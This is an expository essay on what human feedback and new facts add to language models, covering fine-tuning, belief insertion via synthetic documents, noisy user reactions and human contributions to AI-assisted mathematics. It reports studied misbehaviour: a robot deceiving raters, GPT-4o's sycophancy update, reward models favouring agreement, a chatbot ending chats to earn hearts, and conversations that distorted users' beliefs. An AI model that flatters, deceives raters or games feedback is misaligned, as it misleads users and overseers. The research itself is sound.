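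In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen and Llama models but found that most of it was avoidable. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on old facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When they added a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. They call this self-distillation, but the earlier copy, which serves as the teacher, has no extra text in its prompt. The penalty also reduced the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7 when they trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples.

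They also offered a different explanation of the damage. They taught the model which countries some invented places were in, giving some places realistic names such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points. With random codes, it never fell by more than 4 points. Names partway between the two caused intermediate damage.

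Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores a vector k for each place and a vector u for each possible answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of answer y for Milan by roughly

η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The first part pushes the answer towards Greece. The second measures how similar the model's representations of the two places are, and determines how much of that push reaches Milan.

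This is a problem for the guessing explanation, because training on facts about random codes should encourage just as much guessing. But the experiment covered only one type of question, so it doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm spread to other types. If the overlap explanation is right, the laboratory protocol is risky to train on, because it concerns proteins and buffers the model has already learned a lot about.

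### Reciting a fact and reasoning with it

A model that has learned the protocol may still fail to use it, for example to work out that an experiment needs twenty more minutes. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that models often can't combine facts they have memorized. They taught models separate facts, such as which gene is expressed in embryos (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin), then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions.

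The networks contained the information, but apparently in the wrong layers. Dai and colleagues took the model's internal representation of the first item in the question and copied it from one layer to another. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. For the largest Qwen model it rose from 12.4% to 50.4%, compared with 19.4% when they copied a representation from an unrelated fact. Having that model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 39.0%, so the gap may matter less for models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers also devised a training method that brings the middle layers' representations closer to those of later layers. It nearly doubled two-step accuracy in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models.

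The wording of the training data matters too. One of O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked models whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded the answers leniently, accepting any that included the fact, and strictly, requiring the right conclusion. Models trained repeatedly on the same statement scored 26 to 28 points lower on the strict grade than on the lenient one. With 24 varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Repeating the statement for longer didn't help.

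Other researchers produce variety on a far larger scale. In *SPA* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on rewritten versions of 200 short Wikipedia passages, then asked it questions without showing it the passages. With an earlier rewriting method, accuracy rose from 58.2% with 5 rewrites per passage to 70.7% with 27. Their own method used up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or about 4,000 times as much text as the originals. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), models that wrote their own study material recalled 160% to 312% more facts. By the data processing inequality, rewriting can't add anything about the laboratory that the technician didn't say. It makes her sentence easier to learn, but takes a lot of computation.

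The best evidence that a model can reason with an inserted fact comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The trained model applied this claim when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its answers to less closely related questions, such as how much a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. The model generally defended the claims it was trained on through four rounds of argument with another model. When the claims were only in the prompt, the model used them but often gave them up when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were fragile even after training.

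*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix the weakness of prompted facts by training a model to treat a marked part of its prompt as true. The model still dropped facts more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because those models had seen 10,000 documents about their fact, while the prompt-based model had seen 200 to 500 about each of its facts. Resistance to argument also isn't always desirable, since if the technician was wrong about the ice, her colleagues would want the model to accept their correction.

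Slocum and colleagues' results look much better than Dai and colleagues', but Slocum's team used a much larger model and an easier test. Their judge decided only whether each answer fitted the false claim better than the truth, whereas Dai and colleagues required one particular drug or gene as the answer. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents also described some of what would follow if the false claim were true, so the model may have remembered some of these consequences instead of working them out.

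What a model already knows also affects how widely it generalizes a new lesson. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models arbitrary emblems for places in a fictional novel, for example that the emblem of Paris is a crab. Every European place had a crab, but the models weren't told this rule. Mehri and Schütze then tested whether a model would give Munich a crab too. Across 70 kinds of relation, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92 in eleven models) with how easily a linear classifier could read the underlying category from the model's representations before training. A model's ability to state the category predicted success less well. So a model that learns that three proteins need ice might or might not extend this to related proteins, even if it can name the family they belong to.

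### Teaching one fact after another

A laboratory would have many such facts to teach. O'Neill and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on twenty facts, one at a time, and then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of questions correctly when it had learned every fact by repetition and 46% when it had learned every fact from varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

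How a fact was first taught made no clear difference to whether the model retained it, but how later facts were taught did. After ten more facts, accuracy on the first averaged about 8% if the later ones were taught as repeated statements and 46% if they were taught through varied examples. The old facts hadn't disappeared completely. When the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. In about 70% of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later.

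Varied examples also changed the weights less, which may explain part of their advantage, but they didn't prevent damage to the model's other abilities. After the model was taught twenty facts this way, it could use fewer than half of them, and its score on a small set of general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A developer who taught the facts together, mixed with ordinary text, might well do better, but for a list this short, a file of notes would be far cheaper and safer.

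### Know-how that experts rarely write down

The technician could put the ice step into a sentence, though nobody in her laboratory had. Other know-how is harder to express. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi called it *tacit knowledge*, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face, for example, without being able to explain how. Similarly, the technician may see that a sample is about to clump but be unable to describe what she sees.

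Preference labels partly avoid this problem, because a person can choose the better of two answers without explaining the choice. Lambert similarly argues for using them because people can't write a formula for what they value, but each label conveys a little of it.

Developers can get more from specialists by paying them for worked solutions, grading criteria or corrections. A worked solution may include steps the expert would not have thought to mention when giving general advice. Grading criteria list what a good answer must contain (for example, "tells the user to chill the tubes first"), and a model can use them to score many answers. A correction is the most likely of the three to be new to the model, because it shows where the model's own advice differs from the expert's.

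Lambert describes how developers buy preference data, the best documented kind. The buyer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks under a smaller contract of around $500,000. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, while they are still refining the instructions, and hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. This refinement suggests that developers' standards are partly tacit, since they discover what they want by looking at the data they receive.

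Measured gains from specialists' knowledge are hard to find. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and standard contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. The comparisons of human and AI labels described earlier mostly covered everyday helpfulness and summaries, so they provide little evidence about specialists' knowledge.

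Although people don't write tacit knowledge down, it isn't necessarily new to the corpus, because a model may be able to infer it from what they do write. Mehri and Schütze give the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. A model should assume that French is her native language even if nobody has written that down. Similarly, the corpus may not include the fact that a family of proteins needs chilling, but it may contain complaints about clumping, troubleshooting guides and descriptions of experiments that happened to use ice, from which a model might infer it.

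This seems right for know-how that many laboratories share. The crab experiment shows that models can extend patterns nobody has stated to them, although unreliably. But such inference gives the typical answer, and an expert is often most useful when the typical answer is wrong. If the protein clumps because this laboratory is unusually warm, the model would probably give the wrong advice, because the evidence in the corpus supports the supplier's room-temperature instructions.

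A good test would be to record the model's advice before an expert corrects it, then try both the original and corrected advice in the laboratory. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made a similar comparison for complaints in ordinary chats, but they needed a model to judge the results. In the laboratory, researchers could see directly whether the protein clumped.

### Fewer questions on public forums

Know-how can be inferred from text only if people keep publishing text that reveals it. Programmers have long done this on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was likely to be less of a substitute. After ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to those sites. Later papers cite a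 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs for a 25% fall within six months.

A larger share of the site's new questions are now difficult. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) followed the site until three years after ChatGPT's release. Almost all of the decline in easy questions was on topics that already had many posts, while difficult questions increased whether or not a topic had many posts. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that newer users account for most of the decline and that experienced contributors remain active.

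The decline isn't universal. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in posts that ask for information on Reddit, a large discussion site, and its margin of error rules out a decline of more than 3.4%. These studies also count public posts, not what people type into chatbots, so they don't show directly that the missing questions moved into private chats. That is a plausible inference from the timing and from which questions disappeared.

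If it is correct, the immediate loss to future training corpora is probably small, because existing posts already answer most of the missing questions. Losing public records of which solutions worked may be a greater loss. When a programmer tells a chatbot that the first two fixes failed and the third worked, the company that runs it may have a record of the problem, the failed attempts and the solution. On a public forum, anyone could have read that exchange and any AI developer could have collected it. AI developers still value public posts, and in 2024 OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow to use its content in GPT models.

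## When human feedback carries nothing or misleads

A chat log doesn't show which fix worked unless the user comes back to say so, and most users don't. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no explicit opinion of the previous answer and 17% were negative, leaving about 1% for praise. Most of the 82% were new requests.

### Four conditions for an informative reaction

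Even an explicit reaction shows whether an answer was good only if the person knows enough to judge the answer, sees how it turned out and reports that clearly, and the developer's software reads the message correctly.

Suppose a model writes a deployment script and the user replies, "Great, thanks!" If the script works but leaves a password exposed, a user without security training won't know anything is wrong. If the user hasn't run the script yet, neither of them knows whether the staging server will accept it. A user who has watched it fail may still thank the model for trying, and a program that sorts messages into praise and complaints may count that as praise.

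The data processing inequality applies to this chain. Let W be whether the answer was good, S what the person knows and sees, M the message, and L the label that the developer derives from it. If each depends only on the one before it and on unrelated randomness, then

I(W;L) ≤ I(W;M) ≤ I(W;S).

Better software can bring the first quantity closer to the second, but it can't recover information the user never had. The developer needs another source for that, such as the server log.

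Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected early examples of people who couldn't judge what they were rating. In one study, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors. In another, people watched flat images of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the viewer, because the raters couldn't tell this from reaching for the object.

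Software can also miss feedback that people recognise. GPT-4o-mini missed almost two thirds of the feedback in the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, even though two of the researchers agreed well on which messages were feedback (kappa = 0.70).

### What happens when a model learns from reactions every night

Such errors could compound when a model keeps learning from reactions, because mistakes in one night's training affect the next day's attempts. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this in 127 runs of up to a year. In most of them, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day it attempted 30 requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, training updated a small LoRA adapter so that the model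 would imitate the attempts chosen as lessons, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. The model was regularly tested on 50 unseen requests and scored from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched them.

Kongsilp compared five ways of choosing the lessons. The table shows average scores after 14 days. (The score for the feedback reader comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.)

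| How the lessons were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome, from WebShop's own scoring | 63.2 |
| The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| A feedback reader, a separate small model that classifies the user's reaction | 39.7 |
| The model's own judgment, without the user's words | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

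The models that judged themselves did well at first. After a week they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but all nine runs then declined. In a separate set of year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. Changing the adapter's design didn't prevent the decline. The decline may have happened because between 17% and 47% of the self-chosen lessons were failed attempts. However, among the self-judging runs, a higher share of failures was only weakly associated with a worse result.

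The user in these experiments reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the user more lifelike, with vague replies, silent departures and polite give-ups, and built version 2 of the feedback reader from more varied data. In three of five runs with this version, the model learned on the first night from give-ups that the feedback reader had classified as success, and by the next day its score had fallen to between 0 and 3. In one case, the model had bought nothing and the user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!", which the reader gave the top score with 92% confidence. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

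One to three bad lessons could do this much damage because the model had so little to learn. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps first. After two weeks of correct lessons, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to finish a purchase, and the failures it was thanked for taught it not to. This fits the earlier evidence that a few bits can change a pretrained model's behaviour. A subtler skill might be harder to teach and also harder to undo.

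The reader also had many chances to make a mistake. If 80% of the first day's attempts ended without a purchase, and the user gave up after half of those, as Kongsilp's design for the user specifies, there would be about 12 give-ups that day. Version 2 classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, which implies about two false lessons on the first night. Version 3 first checks whether the message is a clear verdict on the result. Its error rate was 1.0%, which implies about one false lesson on the first night for every eight runs.

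Four of the five runs with version 3 scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that models reached by learning from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one example of giving up on the first night. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Version 3 accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when true outcomes decided which lessons to accept. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause, since some earlier runs held their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons.

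Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces little except failures to learn from. Without the runs that used true outcomes, the correlation is −0.61. The first night provides cleaner evidence, since every run started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a feedback reader, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven, and none of the other 13, ended with a score between 0 and 3.

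These results come from a single-author preprint about very small models, and larger models may judge themselves better. All the users were simulated. Kongsilp designed the shopping user, and the labelling guide for version 3 included an example almost identical to the give-up over the loafers. Models that didn't learn from true outcomes got a second try at rejected tasks and trained on the resulting pairs, so the runs differed in more than the choice of lessons. The experiments show that polite reactions can ruin a model, but not how often this would happen with real users.

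### Sincere thanks for failed work

In another of Kongsilp's experiments, version 3 of the reader interpreted the customers correctly, but the model still learned mostly from failures. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters worked as customer-service agents, and Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. Success depended on the final state of a database that the customers couldn't see. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, then thanked the agent and left even though it hadn't completed the task. Over 30 days, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent.

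The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% when it learned from customers' reactions, and to 13% when it learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The smaller model did no worse with customers' reactions than with true outcomes.

Kongsilp also compared reactions with outcomes in 292 conversations before any training. In retail tasks, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so approval was a sign of success. In airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval was a sign of failure. This is probably because the agent should refuse some airline requests, and people seldom thank an agent for refusing.

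The customers were pleased, and their thanks showed it. The error was to treat those thanks as information about the database.

Adding more raters can correct ordinary mistakes, but not this kind of error. If nine raters each pick the better answer 84% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 99% of the time. But if nine satisfied customers are asked about a database that none of them can see, their answers only confirm that they are satisfied.

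Praise and complaints can also accurately express wishes that a developer doesn't want to satisfy. Liu and colleagues found that users in one collection of conversations often praised a model for going along with attempts to get around its safety rules. *WildReward* describes users complaining when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

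OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. A user may give a thumbs-up because the answer was right or because it agreed with them. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of the ratings from those of the other changes, which included memory and fresher data, so it's unclear from its account how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

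OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the required ones measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that training had rewarded, so the trial wasn't an independent check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

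### How often feedback favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

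Training can turn such a gap in reward into a large change in behaviour. In the ideal case, RLHF weights each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, agreeing answers score 1 point higher than corrections, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. A model that is surer of its facts, and agreed only 1% of the time before training, would agree 7% of the time afterwards.

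Human feedback doesn't always lead to flattery, though. Shapira and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with false beliefs on the questions where agreement scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief will prefer to see it confirmed. If they are right, this is a problem for learning from users, who normally rate answers to their own questions and, although they know best what they want, are also the most likely to share the mistakes in those questions.

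*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it, some immediately. People who received ready-made scripts often replied with words like "perfect", so a rating collected at that moment wouldn't reflect any later regret. Collecting ratings later wouldn't always help, because most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and those users may not be typical.

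### Hearts at the end of a conversation

A signal can be sincere and predictable and still be a poor target for training. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to earn the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

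They then tested the result on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered scores from the helpfulness reward model by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the helpfulness scores by 16%.

The model also began to say goodbye more often. In the version with the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart when they close a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Cursor's coding model had the opposite problem, because its reward led it to ask too many questions.

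Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave. But the reward model had also learned that hearts come at the end of a conversation, so training on its scores encouraged the chatbot to end conversations.

### Training on a model's own outputs

If reactions carry no information about quality, the answers they select are a random sample of the model's own output. Repeatedly training on such samples can cause *model collapse*, in which models degrade over generations as they train on generated data. Kongsilp cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues as evidence of this effect.

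One cause is that rare answers disappear by chance. Suppose a model gives a rare but useful answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns only the frequencies in 100 sampled answers. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the rare answer, in which case neither the successor nor any later generation gives it. Variety, measured as the chance that two random answers differ, shrinks by an average of 1% per generation, so half of it is gone after 69 generations. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. Real networks don't simply copy frequencies, but they also have trouble learning about answers missing from the sample.

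Human selection can counteract this, even if people write nothing themselves and aren't very reliable, because it adds information the samples don't contain. Suppose people keep the rare answer 80% of the time they see it, and other answers 60% of the time. Each round of selection and retraining then multiplies the rare answer's odds by 4/3. Ignoring chance losses, it would rise from 1% of answers to about 15% after ten rounds and 76% after twenty.

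Selection favours an answer only if the people giving feedback lean consistently towards it. If half of them prefer one good answer and half another, selection favours neither, though one of the two can still disappear by chance. If they lean slightly towards flattery, selection makes the model steadily more flattering, much as Yi and colleagues' model took on its verifier's errors.

Kongsilp's simulations show both protection and redirection, although an automatic check of the true outcome did the selecting. After 365 days of training only on its own successful attempts, one shopping model still scored 61, so learning from its own output did no harm by itself.

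The same kind of selection worked less well for the customer-service models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model practised airline and retail tasks, but about 72% of its correct lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded more often. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. With three runs and small tests, only the telecom drop is clearly larger than the noise. Still, that drop suggests that a model can lose some abilities even if every lesson is correct, because selecting successes favours the tasks it already does well.

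### Raters who ask a model

Human selection adds outside information only if the raters make the choices themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay raters per example, which encourages raters to cut corners. They also cite 2023 work by Veselovsky and colleagues for the claim that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots.

A rater who copies a chatbot's choice passes on what the chatbot learned in training and adds no judgment of their own. If the developer is trying to improve that same chatbot, the feedback is just the model's own judgment. This may do little harm on tasks where AI labels work as well as human ones, but the developer has paid human rates for a label that a model could have supplied far more cheaply.

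Copying can also make the data look better. In the earlier example, raters agree 73% of the time, are right 84% of the time and supply 0.36 bits per label. If half of them start copying the same chatbot, which is also right 84% of the time but makes different mistakes, overall agreement rises to about 80% because two raters who copy always agree. A developer who still assumed independent errors would conclude that each label now carried 0.49 bits, although the labels are no more accurate than before and half of them repeat a single opinion. Raters who check the chatbot's choice before submitting it may still add information, but the label doesn't show whether they checked.

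## What people contribute when they solve problems with a model

When a person and a model solve a problem together, the finished program or proof rarely shows who supplied which part, whereas a preference label at least records what the person chose. One therefore has to look at each contribution separately to find out whether the person added information.

### Five things a person can add

Suppose the user whose deployment script failed spends an afternoon fixing it with a coding agent, a model that can run commands and read the results. Several things are broken, and the user decides that the script matters most. The user tells the agent that the network team will reopen port 8080 on Friday, suggests looking at how the script chooses its port, stops the agent when it starts reinstalling Python, and confirms at the end that the right data arrived.

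| What the user does | New to the corpus? | New to the model? | Selects among the model's own proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the problem | Yes, because it depends on the company's needs | Yes | No |
| Says when the port will reopen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests where to look | Probably not, because it is standard advice | Only if the agent wouldn't have looked there | No |
| Stops the reinstallation | Only if the reason is local | Often | Yes |
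| Confirms that the data arrived | Yes | Yes, unless the agent can check | Yes |

In research, a mathematician who picks a famous open problem doesn't give the model any information its training data lacks, but a hint from the mathematician may be the most original part of the project.

The agent also gets information from sources other than people. If it runs the script, the server returns an error message, and if the user runs the script and pastes in the same message, the user has only passed it on. Adding T, for everything that tools and experiments return, to the earlier formula for the corpus X, a person's feedback F and an unknown fact W gives

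I(W; T and F together | X) = I(W;T|X) + I(W;F|X,T).

The last term is the information the person adds beyond the corpus and the tool results. It is zero for the pasted error message but positive for the news about Friday, because no test of the server today would reveal the network team's plans.

### The goal as hidden information

The user's choice of problem is a fact about the user, and the agent often has to infer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) built a formal model of this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In what researchers now usually call an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_M; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_M are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability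 for each possible value and updates it by Bayes' theorem whenever the person acts:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × P(a_H | s, θ).

Suppose the user could have any of four goals, all equally likely, and begins by opening the server log.

| Goal | Probability before | Chance of opening the log first | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why the deployment failed | 25% | 100% | 50% |
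| Report the failure to the network team | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Send the data by another route | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cancel the deployment | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The agent's uncertainty falls from log₂(4) = 2 bits to log₂(2) = 1 bit, so the move conveyed one bit. If the agent had to guess the goal, its chance of being right would rise from 25% to 50%. It may not need to guess yet, because collecting the relevant log lines helps with both remaining goals.

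People are less consistent than this. If they opened the log first 90% of the time under the first two goals and 10% of the time under the others, seeing that move would leave the goals with probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, and it would convey only 0.53 bits. But people can make their actions more informative on purpose. If each goal had its own characteristic first move, that move would convey both bits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so nobody has to program either behaviour. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best action depends on both the goal and the machine's current beliefs.

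Real goals are far more varied. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. If all of those were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,300 bits, or 1,300 moves as informative as opening the log. An assistant can manage with far fewer if it already has a good idea of what people usually want, which a pretraining corpus can provide. The corpus therefore complements the person's contribution by reducing how much the person has to convey.

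The framework assumes that the person knows θ from the start. That fits someone repairing a server better than a researcher, who may only recognise a good question after seeing some results. The machine's belief about θ also isn't stored in its weights. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which the person's private information can differ from round to round while both sides learn how to act. Skill at signalling and interpreting carries over between rounds, but the assistant still has to learn each new goal.

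### Which problem to try

In several recent mathematical results, people contributed little beyond the question. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem. The conjecture was already well known, so Mathew's suggestion contained nothing that the training data lacked.

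Such a suggestion can still be valuable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counted 652 open problems on a website about questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Suppose a model could solve ten of them at reasonable cost, but nobody knew which ten. Someone who tried the problems in random order would need about 59 attempts on average to solve one. A person who named one of the ten would provide about 6 bits of information and, at $300 per attempt, save about $17,500.

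Something similar may have happened after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that two earlier models then proved one of the results in ordinary chats. If those models couldn't look up the published solution, they had only needed someone to ask them the question.

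Even a mistaken rumour might help in this way. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents produced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says it began this work on September 1, after hearing a rumour later traced to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and finished by September 6. The rumour led OpenAI to believe that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, but they had solved a related problem about the simpler Euler equations.

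One way to test how much a person's prompting mattered is to check whether models can solve the same problem without it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to get the first solution to one of the open problems collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three models, including GPT-5.4, could then solve the problem at least some of the time in the institute's standard test setup. The models evidently didn't need Barreto and Price's particular prompts.

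### Ideas and wrong turns

A hint can contribute more than a question. In November 2026 Alpöge published what he said was a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations and Claude calculated how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he isn't yet expert in the parts it worked out.

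His substitute follows from the axioms of mathematics, so by the strict definition it wasn't new to the corpus. There is a little evidence about whether it was new to Claude. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, though it proved a new result about the closely related zeta function. It succeeded only when it worked with Alpöge. This suggests that his idea mattered, but the two attempts probably also differed in the version of Claude, the time spent and the amount of computation. A fairer test would give the same model the 1969 proof and the same amount of time and computation, once with the idea of the chain and once without it.

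Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says many mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could have discovered alone. That may be right, but while 167 years of failed attempts are good evidence that people could not have solved the problem alone, there is much less evidence that Claude could not have.

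The human idea can also come from someone who never used the model. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relied on an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Once such an approach is published, a model can learn it from its training data, and the remaining contribution is choosing it from among many others.

An expert who rejects a wrong path gives the model little information but can save it a lot of work. Suppose a proof has ten steps, each with two equally plausible ways to continue, only one of which is correct. If an expert says at each step whether the model chose correctly, ten one-bit verdicts identify the right route among 1,024. A model that got feedback only after completing a route would try about 512 routes on average. The saving depends on the expert recognising a dead end when it first appears, which is hard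 in problems nobody has solved.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet OpenAI also reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours over the previous six months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

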